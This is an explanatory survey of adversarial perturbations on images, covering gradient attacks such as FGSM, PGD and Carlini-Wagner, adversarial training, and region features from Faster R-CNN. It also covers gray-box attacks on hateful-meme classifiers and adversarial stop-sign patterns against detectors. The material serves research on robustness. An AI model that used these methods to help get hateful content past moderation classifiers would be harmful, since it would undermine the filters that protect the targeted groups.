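# Adversarial perturbation of images, from pixels to the region features of object detectors

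## Pixels, object detectors and region features

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input of a machine-learning model, chosen to make the model get the input wrong. The altered input is called an adversarial example if a person still reads it the same way as the original. Researchers first described the effect in 2013, by changing the pixels of images given to image classifiers. By 2020, some of the best content classifiers (models that decide whether a post, image or meme breaks a content rule) took in a picture's region features instead of its pixels. Region features are a set of vectors that an object detector produces to describe the picture. Someone can therefore perturb either the picture or its region features.

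### Images, losses and gradients

A digital color image is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds three numbers, for red, green and blue, usually between 0 and 255. Listing all these numbers in one row turns the image into a vector, *x*. An image 1000 pixels wide and 600 high gives a vector of 1.8 million numbers.

A classifier is a function *f* that turns *x* into probabilities, one for each possible label. Engineers train it using a loss, *L*, a single number that measures how wrong its output is. A common choice is log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. The loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

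The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes. In training, the slopes belong to the model's internal weights: each one gives the rate at which the loss would change if that weight went up a little, and the training procedure moves every weight in the direction that brings the loss down. The same calculation can run one step further back, to the input. The gradient then has 1.8 million entries, one per pixel value, and for a small change δ to the image

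L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ∇ₓL · δ

where ∇ₓL is the gradient with respect to the input. An attacker holds the weights still and moves the pixels in the direction that makes the loss go up. The perturbation budget, epsilon, caps how far they may go, often by limiting the change to any one pixel value.

This works neatly when every operation between the pixels and the loss has a usable slope. In an object detector, some of them don't.

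### One image through Faster R-CNN

An object detector draws boxes around the objects in an image and labels each box. Most region features come from Faster R-CNN (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015), which extends an earlier detector, Fast R-CNN (Girshick, 2015), with a network that proposes boxes.

A convolutional network, the backbone, first condenses the same 1000 × 600 image into a feature map, a coarse grid of about 60 by 40 cells spaced roughly 16 pixels apart in each direction. Each cell holds a vector that summarizes the area around it. In the two backbones that Ren and colleagues tried, each box suggestion drew on a patch of the image 171 or 228 pixels across, much wider than the spacing between cells.

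The proposal network then generates region proposals, or candidate boxes. It starts from nine template boxes at every cell, in three sizes and three shapes, or roughly 20,000 over the whole image. For each template, it outputs a score for whether the box contains any object and four corrections that shift and stretch the box to fit. Many of the resulting boxes are near-duplicates because neighboring templates fit the same object. Non-maximum suppression removes these by keeping the highest-scoring box, deleting every box that overlaps it too much, and repeating with the next-highest box that remains. Overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Ren and colleagues set the limit at 0.7, which left about 2,000 boxes per image, and in normal use their detector kept only the 300 highest-scoring ones.

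These boxes vary in size, but the layers that follow require an input of fixed size. Girshick addressed this with region-of-interest pooling, which divides the part of the feature map inside the box into a fixed grid, say 7 × 7, and keeps the largest value in each compartment, separately for each channel. A box that spans 21 by 14 cells of the map has compartments of 3 by 2 cells. A smaller box has smaller compartments, but its output is also 7 × 7.

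Further layers turn each pooled block into a single vector, which feeds two output layers. One gives a probability for every label, including "background", and the other adjusts the edges of the box once more. A last round of non-maximum suppression, run separately for each label, removes the remaining duplicate boxes.

*Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Models under Realistic Gray Box Assumptions* (Evtimov, Howes and colleagues, 2020) defines a region feature as the output of the layer that feeds the final classification layer, taken for each box that survives non-maximum suppression. The label itself goes unused, which is sensible because the vector can retain some information that the label "dog" omits, such as the dog's color, its posture and what is next to it.

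Some properties of this pipeline make pixel attacks harder. Non-maximum suppression either keeps a box or deletes it, so it provides no useful gradient, and a slight change in the scores can change which boxes survive. The positions of the boxes also depend on the pixels, but one of the training schemes in *Faster R-CNN* ignores that part of the gradient. However, an attacker can also change pixels outside the box. Girshick points out that the features of one region often depend on the entire image, so a change to the background can alter the feature vector for the person in front of it.

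### Bottom-up attention features

With *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering*, Anderson, He and colleagues (2017) made Faster R-CNN a general source of image features for other models. They called this use of it bottom-up attention because the detector chooses regions from the image alone, without using the question that another model must answer.

Anderson and colleagues trained the detector on Visual Genome, a collection of densely annotated photographs, with 1,600 object labels and 400 attribute labels. The benchmark Ren and colleagues used for most of their tests has only 20 object categories. For each box, the last convolutional layers produce a small block of features, and averaging over the positions in that block gives a vector of 2,048 numbers. Anderson and colleagues kept every box where the detector's confidence in some label passed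 0.2, up to 100 boxes per image. They found that taking the top 36 worked almost as well.

Thirty-six vectors of 2,048 numbers come to 73,728 numbers. For the model downstream, that is the picture. The 1.8 million pixel values are gone.

### Hateful memes, and the classifiers that read them

Much of the work on attacking such systems uses one dataset, introduced in *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020). The group, at Facebook AI, assembled 10,000 memes and set the task of classifying each as hateful or not from its image and text. They defined hate as a direct or indirect attack on people based on characteristics such as ethnicity, religion, sex or disability. Attacks include dehumanizing speech, statements of inferiority and calls for exclusion.

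The dataset is hard because a meme's meaning can depend on the combination of picture and text. Kiela and colleagues give the example of the line "love the way you smell today". The line and a photograph of a skunk are each harmless alone, but together they make an insult. With a photograph of roses instead, the meme is harmless. Wherever they could, the annotators replaced the image or text of a hateful meme with the smallest change that made it harmless. Kiela and colleagues called the results benign confounders, and they make up 40% of the test set. A model that has only learned to associate certain words or kinds of picture with hate will make errors on them.

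Trained annotators classified 84.7% of the test memes correctly. Models that used only the image scored between 52% and 53%, where guessing gives 50%, and a model that used only the text scored 62.8%. The best baseline combined the two and reached 69.5%. These classifiers make many errors without any attack, so anyone who measures an attack on them has to separate those errors from the ones the attack caused.

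That best baseline was VisualBERT (Li, Yatskar and colleagues, 2019). It extends BERT, a language model that represents a sentence as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words), each with its own vector. VisualBERT adds a token for each box. To make this token, it projects the region feature to the length of the text vectors, 768 numbers in the standard configuration, then adds a marker that identifies the token as coming from an image. The word and box tokens go through twelve transformer layers together. In each layer, self-attention computes a new vector for every token as a weighted mix of all the others, so the vector for "smell" can include information from the box around the skunk. For classification, an output layer converts the result into a label.

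UNITER (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) works in much the same way but also encodes each box's location as seven numbers: four edge coordinates, width, height and area. Moving a box therefore changes UNITER's input through both the box's contents and its coordinates.

In the public competition on the dataset, Velioglu and Rose (2020) took third place among 3,173 participants with a group of VisualBERT models, described in *Detecting Hate Speech in Memes Using Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches*. Lippe, Holla and colleagues (2020) came fourth with a group of UNITER models, described in *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes*. They scored 0.811 and 0.805 respectively, where the score is the probability that a model ranks a random hateful meme above a random harmless one.

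Researchers choose the number of boxes. Li and colleagues tried several settings on a task about pairs of photographs, and accuracy rose from 64.8% with 9 boxes to 66.7% with 36 and 67.4% with 144. For memes, *HateProof* (Aggarwal, Mathew and colleagues, 2023) fixed the number at 36 for both VisualBERT and UNITER.

### Grid features

Grid features are a simpler way to describe an image, without boxes. Each grid feature is the vector in one fixed cell of a network's feature map, and together the vectors represent the whole image. Jiang, Misra and colleagues (2020) compared grid and region features in *In Defense of Grid Features for Visual Question Answering*. They pretrained a detector on Visual Genome, discarded all its box-related steps and kept the feature map. A 1000 × 600 image then gave a 32 × 19 grid of 608 vectors.

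On questions about images, the grid version scored 66.27% and the region version, with 100 boxes, scored 66.13%. The grid version was much faster. Choosing boxes and computing their features took up 98.3% of the region model's running time, and removing those steps cut the time per image from 0.89 seconds to 0.02. Jiang and colleagues concluded that region features succeeded more because of the rich labels in Visual Genome and high-resolution input than because of the boxes.

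Li and colleagues avoided grids in VisualBERT because grids meant longer input sequences and longer training. A grid is easier for an attacker to deal with in one respect, because no perturbation can delete a cell or move it onto a different object.

### Why the detector stayed frozen

Engineers could in principle train the detector together with the classifier on top of it, but they mostly didn't. Anderson and colleagues trained their detector for about five days on eight graphics processors, then kept its features fixed while they trained the models that used them. They also published their code, trained models and precomputed features online, so others didn't have to repeat the training. According to Jiang and colleagues, extraction was so slow that most leading models used features that had been computed once and stored. Training a model on stored features can't update the detector's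 weights. Jiang and colleagues add that adjusting the box positions for a new task would probably require extra annotations of object locations, which are expensive.

The result is usually a frozen extractor, a pretrained component that engineers use without changing it. But in the region-based baselines for the Hateful Memes task, Kiela and colleagues let the last layer of the feature extractor adapt, though everything below it was still the public detector. Li and colleagues also retrained the image network for one of their four tasks because it helped a little.

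As Evtimov and colleagues note, grid models were light enough to train end to end, so the network a company deploys would have weights that nobody outside the company has seen. In a system that uses region features, anyone can download the object detector that extracts the features for free.

### What the attacker knows

That difference matters because the strength of an attack depends on how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model's architecture and weights and can compute any gradient. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no knowledge of the model's internals. Aggarwal and colleagues describe a black-box attacker as one who can still submit inputs and see the outputs, but an attacker may lack even that access.

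In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge of the system. Evtimov and colleagues argue that this is the realistic case for content classifiers, and they distinguish five attackers. The strongest has the whole model. The second has only the training dataset, and can use it to build a similar model to practice on. The third has only the feature extractor, as would anyone who correctly guesses which public detector a platform uses. The last two have no part of the system. One knows enough machine learning to craft perturbations against unrelated public vision models, and the other can only add random noise.

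### Two ways to attack region features

The phrase "attacking region features" has two meanings in this literature. If *g* is the frozen detector, *h* is the classifier on top of it and *t* is the text of the meme, the normal output for an image *x* is h(g(x), t).

A region-feature perturbation adds a change η to the vectors after the detector has produced them:

h(g(x) + η, t)

A feature-targeted image attack adds a change δ to the pixels, chosen so that the detector produces vectors the attacker wants:

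h(g(x + δ), t)

Gan, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Adversarial Training for Vision-and-Language Representation Learning*, added perturbations to the region features of UNITER while training it. Their stated aim was to improve accuracy on ordinary inputs, not to produce adversarial images. Their formulas show a perturbation added to the image, and only the surrounding text makes clear that it is added to the extracted features. Evtimov and colleagues, who did change pixels, remarked that the earlier work had never produced images that would generate the perturbed features.

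The two changes are subject to different constraints. Adding η can change each of the 73,728 numbers independently, and in the method of Gan and colleagues the boxes and their coordinates stay the same. A pixel change has to pass through the detector, where overlapping boxes use the same cells of the feature map, so their vectors tend to change together. The boxes themselves may also shift or disappear. The budgets are in different units, so an epsilon on feature vectors does not translate into an epsilon on pixel values.

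Perturbing pixels and perturbing region features also require different kinds of access. Someone who posts a meme controls its pixels and text. To add η to the region features, they would need access to the platform's system between the detector and the classifier, and someone with that access would have little need for an adversarial example. The engineers who train the classifier do have this access, so perturbing the features directly suits training. Even if a given η fools the classifier, there may be no image within the pixel budget, or no image at all, for which the detector would output g(x) + η.

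## How adversarial perturbations were defined on pixels

Most later work starts from the definition in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). Szegedy and colleagues developed a way to search for misclassified images very close to a photograph that the network classifies correctly, and they found one near every image they tried. Researchers at the time tended to assume that the network would also be right about such close images, because a tiny change to a photograph doesn't normally change what is in it.

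### The nearest image with the wrong label

Scale the pixel values so that 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. An image with *m* values is then a point in [0,1]^m, a box with *m* dimensions. Let f(x) stand for the label that the classifier picks for image *x*, and let *l* be some other label. Szegedy and colleagues wanted the perturbation *r* (the δ of the previous section) that solves

minimize ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0,1]^m

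Here ‖r‖₂ is the ordinary length of *r*, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The condition on f makes the classifier output the label the attacker chose, and the box constraint keeps every pixel value in the valid range, so the result is still an image. The solution is the image nearest to *x* that the classifier labels *l*. The formula doesn't account for human perception, so whether a person still sees x + r the same way depends on *r* being small.

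For a deep network this problem is too hard to solve exactly, because the region of images labeled *l* has no simple shape. Szegedy and colleagues therefore turned the condition on the label into a penalty:

minimize c·|r| + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0,1]^m

The loss is low when the classifier gives the wrong label *l* a high probability, so minimizing this term changes the image toward one classified as *l*, while the other term keeps it close to *x*. The sum was minimized with L-BFGS, an optimization method that uses the gradients from its recent steps to estimate how the function curves, which helps it choose better steps than plain gradient descent.

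The constant *c* sets how heavily the optimization penalizes distance from *x*. If it's too high, leaving the image unchanged minimizes the objective, and if it's too low, the image gets the label *l* but ends up further from *x* than necessary. An outer line search therefore tries different values of *c* and reruns the whole optimization for each. Szegedy and colleagues describe it as looking for the smallest *c* that works, which is probably a slip, since a small *c* penalizes distance only weakly. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, restate it as a search for the *c* that gives the closest adversarial example.

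The penalty version would find the nearest adversarial example if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point). A neural network's loss is not convex, so the method finds a nearby adversarial example that may not be the nearest.

Szegedy and colleagues measured an average distortion of 0.0065 over 64 randomly chosen examples on AlexNet, then a leading network for classifying photographs. If distortion here means the root-mean-square change per pixel value, as it does in their other experiments, this is a typical change of about 1.7 brightness levels out of 255. AlexNet labeled every altered image printed in the paper "ostrich".

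### Transfer between networks

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples made for one network also fool others. There was reason to doubt it, because training starts from random weights and the exact position of a network's errors should depend on the training run. They used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, each a gray image of 784 pixels. They trained several models, made adversarial examples for each from the training images, and fed these to the others. As a control, they added Gaussian noise, random changes drawn from a bell curve, to the same images.

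The table below shows some of their results. Each cell gives the share of altered images that the model at the head of the column got wrong. The linear models have no hidden layers, and "heavily regularized" means that training kept the weights very small. The two networks each have two hidden layers, with 100 units per layer in one and 200 in the other. The autoencoder model classifies digits using features that a network learned by compressing and reconstructing digit images.

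| Images altered to fool | Average distortion | Linear model | 100-unit network | 200-unit network | Autoencoder model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.062 | 100% | 2% | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| Linear model, heavily regularized | 0.14 | 71.9% | 48.1% | 47% | 34.4% |
| 100-unit network | 0.058 | 28.9% | 100% | 6.6% | 2% |
| 200-unit network | 0.065 | 38.2% | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% |
| Autoencoder model | 0.086 | 23.4% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% |
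| Nothing (Gaussian noise) | 0.1 | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Nothing (Gaussian noise) | 0.3 | 15.6% | 5% | 4.3% | 3.1% |

Noise with a distortion of 0.3 made the 100-unit network misclassify 5% of images, while perturbations less than half that size, made for a different model, made it misclassify 48.1%. A perturbation's direction therefore matters far more than its size, and several models share some of the harmful directions. Perturbations transfer unevenly between models, though, and several of the off-diagonal error rates in the table are only 2% or 3%, hardly higher than those from noise.

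In a further test, Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves of 30,000 and trained networks on each. Adversarial examples made for a network trained on one half caused a network of the same design, trained on the other half, to misclassify 5.9% of test images, against 2.4% for noise of the same size. This effect was weak, but when they scaled each perturbation up to a distortion of 0.1 without changing its direction, the error rose to 43%, while noise of that size caused only 2.7%. An attacker who has neither the model nor its training images can therefore still cause errors, provided they accept a somewhat larger change to the image.

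### Evasion before deep image classifiers

Earlier the same year, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) had already used gradient descent to get malicious files past classifiers, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*. Their main case was malware hidden in PDF documents, and they illustrated the method on handwritten digits.

Szegedy and colleagues fixed the outcome and minimized the distance, whereas Biggio and colleagues fixed a maximum distance from the original sample and minimized the classifier's score for "malicious" within it. They reasoned that an attacker should want the classifier to be confidently wrong, because a sample that only just crosses the boundary stops working as soon as the defender shifts the threshold a little. Most work on images now also fixes a budget, epsilon, and maximizes the loss within it.

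Biggio and colleagues also considered an attacker who doesn't have the classifier. Such an attacker can collect similar data, label it by querying the real system if possible, train a surrogate model on it and attack the surrogate. The researchers worried that the descent might reach regions where the surrogate had no training data and its scores meant little. To prevent this, they added a term that favors points resembling known harmless samples, though this required a larger change to the file.

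### Why many tiny changes add up

Neither paper explained why image classifiers are so easy to fool. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples are so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet so densely spread that one lies near every test image, much as there is a rational number near every real number. They also computed, for each layer of AlexNet, an upper limit on how much the layer can stretch a small change. The eight limits multiply to roughly 790,000, which is too large to prove the network safe but doesn't prove it vulnerable, because an actual perturbation need not reach the limit in every layer.

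Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a much simpler account. Suppose a model computes a score by multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the results, w·x. Change the input by δ and the score moves by w·δ. If no entry of δ may exceed ε in size, the biggest possible increase comes from moving every input by exactly ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative:

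δ = ε · sign(w)

With *n* inputs and weights of average size *m*, the score goes up by εmn. This increase grows with the number of inputs, even though ε, the limit on the change to each input, stays the same.

A color image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, contains 150,528 numbers. If every weight is +0.001 or −0.001, and the attacker moves each input by 1/255, a single brightness level, in the direction of its weight's sign, each input adds about 0.0000039 to the score and all of them together add 0.59. If the attacker chose the signs at random, most of the contributions would cancel, and the typical shift would be εm√n, or about 0.0015, which is 388 times smaller for a change that looks just as faint. With four brightness levels instead of one, the matched signs shift the score by 2.36, enough to raise a probability from 20% to 73% in a model that turns scores into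 probabilities with the logistic curve.

The example explains the noise rows in the table, since random noise moves each pixel up or down at random. It also explains why models with no hidden layers are vulnerable. Fooling the lightly regularized linear model on MNIST took an average distortion of 0.062, about the same as for the two deeper networks, which would be odd if adversarial examples came from the complexity of deep networks. The example also helps explain transfer, since models that learn the same task from similar data may well end up with similar weights, and the same pattern of signs would then work against all of them.

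### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network isn't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it is close enough. Engineers deliberately choose components that behave in a nearly linear way, because networks built from them are easier to train. For a small change, the approximation in the previous section applies: the loss moves by about ∇ₓL · δ. The gradient then plays the part of the weights, and the best perturbation within the budget is

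δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL)

This is the fast gradient sign method. It requires one gradient, whereas L-BFGS requires many for each value of *c* in the line search. The method changes every pixel with a nonzero slope by the full amount allowed, so it does not search for the smallest change that causes a misclassification.

On MNIST, with ε = 0.25 on the scale from 0 to 1, the fast gradient sign method caused a maxout network (a type of deep network that was then among the best on this dataset) to misclassify 89.4% of the altered test images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Goodfellow and colleagues defended changing pixels by a quarter of the full range on the grounds that nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or no ink, and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. Much smaller changes are enough in photographs. With ε = 0.007, they changed the label that GoogLeNet, a large photograph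 classifier, gave to an image. On that network's internal scale, 0.007 corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

The fast gradient sign attack takes so little computation that it can run during training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained the maxout network on the average of two losses, one on the original image and one on the same image after the attack, which they recomputed as the weights changed. The network's error rate on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but its average confidence on the examples it still misclassified was 81.4%.

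The direction of the perturbation mattered in training, as it had in the attack. In a control experiment that used random changes of the same maximum size, a network trained with +ε or −ε added at random to each pixel still got 86.2% of the adversarial examples wrong, and one trained with noise drawn uniformly between −ε and +ε got 90.4% wrong.

This training slightly improved the network's accuracy on clean digits, which is odd given what came later. Its error on the unaltered test set fell from 0.94% to 0.84%, and then to about 0.78% with a larger network. Szegedy and colleagues had seen a similar gain, mostly from perturbing a network's hidden layers, and the work on region features later returned to that idea.

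### Projected gradient descent

The 17.9% figure is the error rate under the same one-step attack that the network was trained against. That attack computes the gradient once, at the original image, and changes each pixel by the maximum allowed amount in the direction that the gradient predicts will increase the loss. If the gradient changes between the original image and the perturbed one, a different allowed perturbation may increase the loss more.

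The remedy is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one:

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any point outside the permitted region to the nearest point inside it. When the limit applies to each pixel value separately, projection is clipping. If a pixel starts at 100 and the budget is 4 levels, its value must stay between 96 and 104. If it has reached 104 and the gradient still points up, a step of one level takes it to 105 and the projection returns it to 104. A pixel that starts at 253 can't go past 255, the maximum pixel value.

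Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeatedly takes a step along the gradient and projects the sample back whenever it has moved too far. When the aim is to raise the loss, the method is actually gradient ascent. Biggio and colleagues had already used this loop, but in the image literature it grew out of an iterated version of the fast gradient sign method, which Carlini and Wagner note gave better results than the single step. This improvement shows a limit of the linear explanation, because more steps would gain nothing if the loss were linear across the whole box of allowed perturbations.

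### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner went back to the smallest-change version of the problem and asked which penalty works best. Their answer bypasses the probabilities and uses the logits, the raw scores that the network's final step, the softmax, converts into probabilities. Write Z(x′)ᵢ for the logit of label *i* and *t* for the label the attacker wants. The attack solves

minimize ‖δ‖₂² + c · max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x + δ)ᵢ − Z(x + δ)ₜ , −κ )

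The inner difference is the highest logit among the other labels minus the logit of *t*. If "cat" has a logit of 9 and the target, "dog", has 6, the difference is 3, and reducing the penalty moves the image toward "dog". With κ = 0, the penalty reaches its minimum once the two logits are equal, and from then on the optimizer only has to make the change smaller. A larger κ requires the logit of "dog" to exceed all others by at least κ, which takes more distortion but makes the example more likely to transfer. Carlini and Wagner kept the pixels in range by writing each one as a function with values between 0 and 1, and they searched over *c* as Szegedy and colleagues had.

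Using logits helps an attack because when a network assigns almost all its probability to one class, the softmax barely responds to small changes in the logits, and gradients computed through it can shrink to almost nothing. A defense that pushes the network to such extreme probabilities can therefore appear strong while only shrinking the gradients that attacks use. Carlini and Wagner tested their attacks on defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened probabilities of a first. This defense had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded every time.

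After this episode, researchers learned to distrust robustness figures. Robust accuracy is the share of images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. A better attack can only lower it, so every published number is an upper limit. Most papers now use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks run together, but even AutoAttack can miss perturbations that fool the model. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, a model that uses a method called MeanSparse has a robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, of 75.28% under AutoAttack and 73.10% under an attack adapted to the model.

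### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training in its modern form puts PGD inside the training loop. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, write the objective as

min over θ of Σᵢ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L( f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ )

where θ stands for the model's weights and yᵢ for the correct label of image xᵢ. For each batch of images, the inner maximization runs a few steps of PGD against the current weights. The outer minimization then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the images that result. As the weights move, old adversarial examples stop working, so the procedure has to make new ones for every batch. Each PGD step needs its own pass forward and backward through the network, and Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that the whole thing takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training.

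Adversarial training usually also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the adversarially trained models on RobustBench with normally trained models of the same architecture. The 30 models for ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories, were on average 8.52 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than their normally trained counterparts. The differences ranged from 0.39 points more accurate to 20.51 points less accurate. Several of the normally trained models used their original training recipes, and newer recipes would probably widen the gap.

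The trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness also appears within a single model. Wang and colleagues varied the number of PGD steps in the last stage of training. Going from one step to three lowered accuracy on clean images from 75.0% to 73.0% and raised accuracy on attacked images from 50.6% to 52.5%. Models that combine images and language show the same trade-off. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) describes a significant loss of clean performance as a known consequence of adversarial fine-tuning.

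Larger models and datasets considerably reduce the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues trained a model with a billion parameters on more than a billion captioned images from the web. It reached 83.9% on clean ImageNet photographs and 71.0% under AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255, where the best earlier model had 78.9% and 59.6%. That still appears to be the highest published figure as of late 2026, though the RobustBench leaderboard doesn't include it. When Bunzel examined the leaderboard's ImageNet list in July 2026, the newest entry dated from 2024 and the top one, another MeanSparse model, had 62.12% robust and 78.80% clean accuracy. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, June 2026) still used the models of Wang and colleagues as its large-scale robust image encoders.

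After more than a decade of work, the best model is still wrong on 29% of photographs altered by four brightness levels per pixel value, compared with 16% of unaltered photographs.

### What the norm stands for

All of these results depend on a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a change. Carlini and Wagner describe three in common use. L₀ counts the pixels that differ, L₂ is the ordinary length of the change, which Szegedy and colleagues minimized, and L∞ is the largest change to any single value. Carlini and Wagner say that none of the three matches human perception perfectly and decline to judge which is best.

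Goodfellow and colleagues gave a principled argument for using L∞. An 8-bit image discards any difference smaller than 1/255, so a sensible classifier shouldn't react to differences below that level. This justifies a budget of about 1/255. The usual budgets of 4/255 and 8/255 are well above that, so the file format can't justify them. They depend instead on a claim about human eyesight, that people don't notice the changes or don't care about them.

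The norms also permit very different changes. Wang and colleagues tested their models with an L∞ limit of 4/255 and, separately, with an L₂ limit of 2. Changing every value of a 224 × 224 color image by four levels gives an L₂ length of about 6.1, roughly three times the L₂ limit. Changing just four values from zero to full brightness gives an L₂ length of exactly 2, which is within the L₂ limit but far outside the L∞ one. A model can resist changes limited by one norm well and those limited by another poorly. Wang and colleagues list an earlier model, trained only against L∞ changes, that had 48.9% accuracy under L∞ attack and 14.7% under L₁, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. Their own largest model had 71.0% and 46.7%.

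A norm can be too strict as a proxy for what people see. Brightening a whole photograph by ten levels exceeds a budget of 8/255, though nobody would call the result a different picture. Shifting the photograph sideways by one pixel changes pixel values greatly at every sharp edge.

A limit on the L₀ count, the number of pixels changed, can also be too loose. The word "not" in the caption of a 1000 × 600 meme might take up a couple of thousand pixels, well under 1% of the image. Erasing it is a small change by this measure but reverses the meaning, so a classifier that changes its answer may be right.

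A change can affect a network and a human reader very differently. Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a distortion of 1.0 to MNIST digits, which made them almost unreadable, but a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial perturbations with a distortion of about 0.06 left the digits perfectly legible but reduced accuracy to 0%.

The norm can fairly be defended as only a minimum standard. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that are robust to small changes also come to see more as people do. They took four of the strongest robust ImageNet classifiers and used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures on which two of the classifiers gave conflicting answers, such as "lion" and "race car". They then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier matched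 people's choices about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%), while the majority choice of the other participants matched them at least 85% of the time.

The agreement rate of about half is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because when two models give opposite answers to a question with two options, a person must agree with exactly one of them. The average over the four models therefore has to be close to 50% however good they are. The result does show that none of the four reliably agreed with people. A more informative test used 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures. Pictures chosen to divide robust models are a hard test, but people found them much easier than these models did. Two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time, while the models agreed with a participant 67.3% of the time on average.

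### Any valid image

Pixels are a natural place to define an attack because an attacker controls them. Any point in the box [0,1]^m, once its values are rounded to whole brightness levels, is an image file that someone can save and upload. Each pixel value can be set independently of the others, so every combination in the box is possible. If an optimizer finds a perturbed image in the box that still fools the model after rounding, an attacker can use it.

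Other kinds of input are harder to modify than images. Biggio and colleagues point out that an attacker can't feasibly remove content from a malicious PDF, and that adding content may change several of the classifier's features at once. They list whether an attacker can modify the input and whether an attacker can modify the feature vector as separate assumptions. They also warn that features may depend on one another, which is true of an object detector's region features.

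An uploader has no reason to keep changes within epsilon. Biggio and colleagues argued that the distance measure should reflect how much a change disadvantages the attacker. They gave the example of a spammer, who can alter only so many words before the message no longer serves its purpose. Similarly, someone posting a hateful meme can crop it, tint it, add a border or cover it in visible speckle, as long as other people still get the message. These changes are all far outside any budget in this literature.

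## Fooling an object detector by changing pixels

The attacks described so far target a model that gives one label to a whole image. A detector reports many labeled boxes, so an attack on it can succeed in more than one way. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, sort attacks by their effect on the output. Some make objects vanish or get the wrong label, some produce objects that aren't there, and at least one mainly shifts the boxes.

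### Why a classifier attack doesn't simply carry over

*Focused Adversarial Attacks* (Cilloni, Walter and Fleming, 2022) gives the number of candidate boxes per image as about 8,000 in SSD and 100,000 in RetinaNet, two popular object detectors. With 80 possible labels per box, that comes to 640,000 and 8 million scores. In the paper's example photograph, 99.98% of RetinaNet's scores were at or below 0.05, because nearly all the boxes contained nothing of interest. An attack on every score therefore uses most of its computation on boxes that the detector would never report. The gradients for different boxes can also cancel, since a pixel change that spoils one box may help another.

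Changing an image's pixels also changes the detector's region proposals, so a perturbation that works on the old boxes may fail on the new ones. If a box shifts by even a few pixels, region-of-interest pooling can put different cells of the feature map into each compartment of its grid. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) suggested in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* that pooling might disrupt an adversarial pattern.

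An attack that relabels only some of the proposals covering an object fails because of non-maximum suppression. If ten proposals cover the same dog, an attack might change the label of nine. The last round of suppression runs separately for each label, so no other box labeled "dog" is left to suppress the tenth, and the detector still reports the dog.

### Stop signs

Lu and colleagues described a classifier attack that failed on a detector. Earlier in 2017, a group led by Ivan Evtimov had made physical stop signs that image classifiers misclassified. The group cropped the sign out of each video frame before giving it to the classifier. Faster R-CNN, which has to find the sign in the whole frame, reliably detected the same signs. Lu and colleagues concluded that cropping by hand is a poor substitute for the way a detector chooses its boxes.

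They then optimized a pattern against Faster R-CNN itself, by minimizing

Φ(T) = (1/N) Σᵢ max over boxes b in frame i of φ(b)

Here *T* is the pattern on the face of the sign, and φ(b) is the detector's "stop sign" score for box *b*. They pasted the pattern into *N* video frames with the right position, angle and brightness. The maximum selects the highest-scoring box in each frame. If the attack lowers that box's score below another's, it starts lowering the other box's score instead. Each step changed every value in the pattern by one brightness level, in the direction given by the sign of the gradient, and the process usually took hundreds or thousands of steps.

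Lu and colleagues made small changes to ten images of stop signs, altering each image separately, and Faster R-CNN detected none of the signs. However, halving the resolution of each image and then restoring it brought back all ten detections.

Making a pattern that worked from many viewpoints was much harder. Lu and colleagues filmed 22 approaches to stop signs, took five frames from each, and used 12 of the videos to optimize the pattern. Across all 110 frames, Faster R-CNN detected the sign in 1 frame with their first pattern and in 10 with their second. Halving the frames' resolution and then restoring it raised these counts only to 8 and 18. But the changes to the sign were large and obvious. Penalizing difference from an ordinary stop sign altered the look of the pattern but didn't make the change small.

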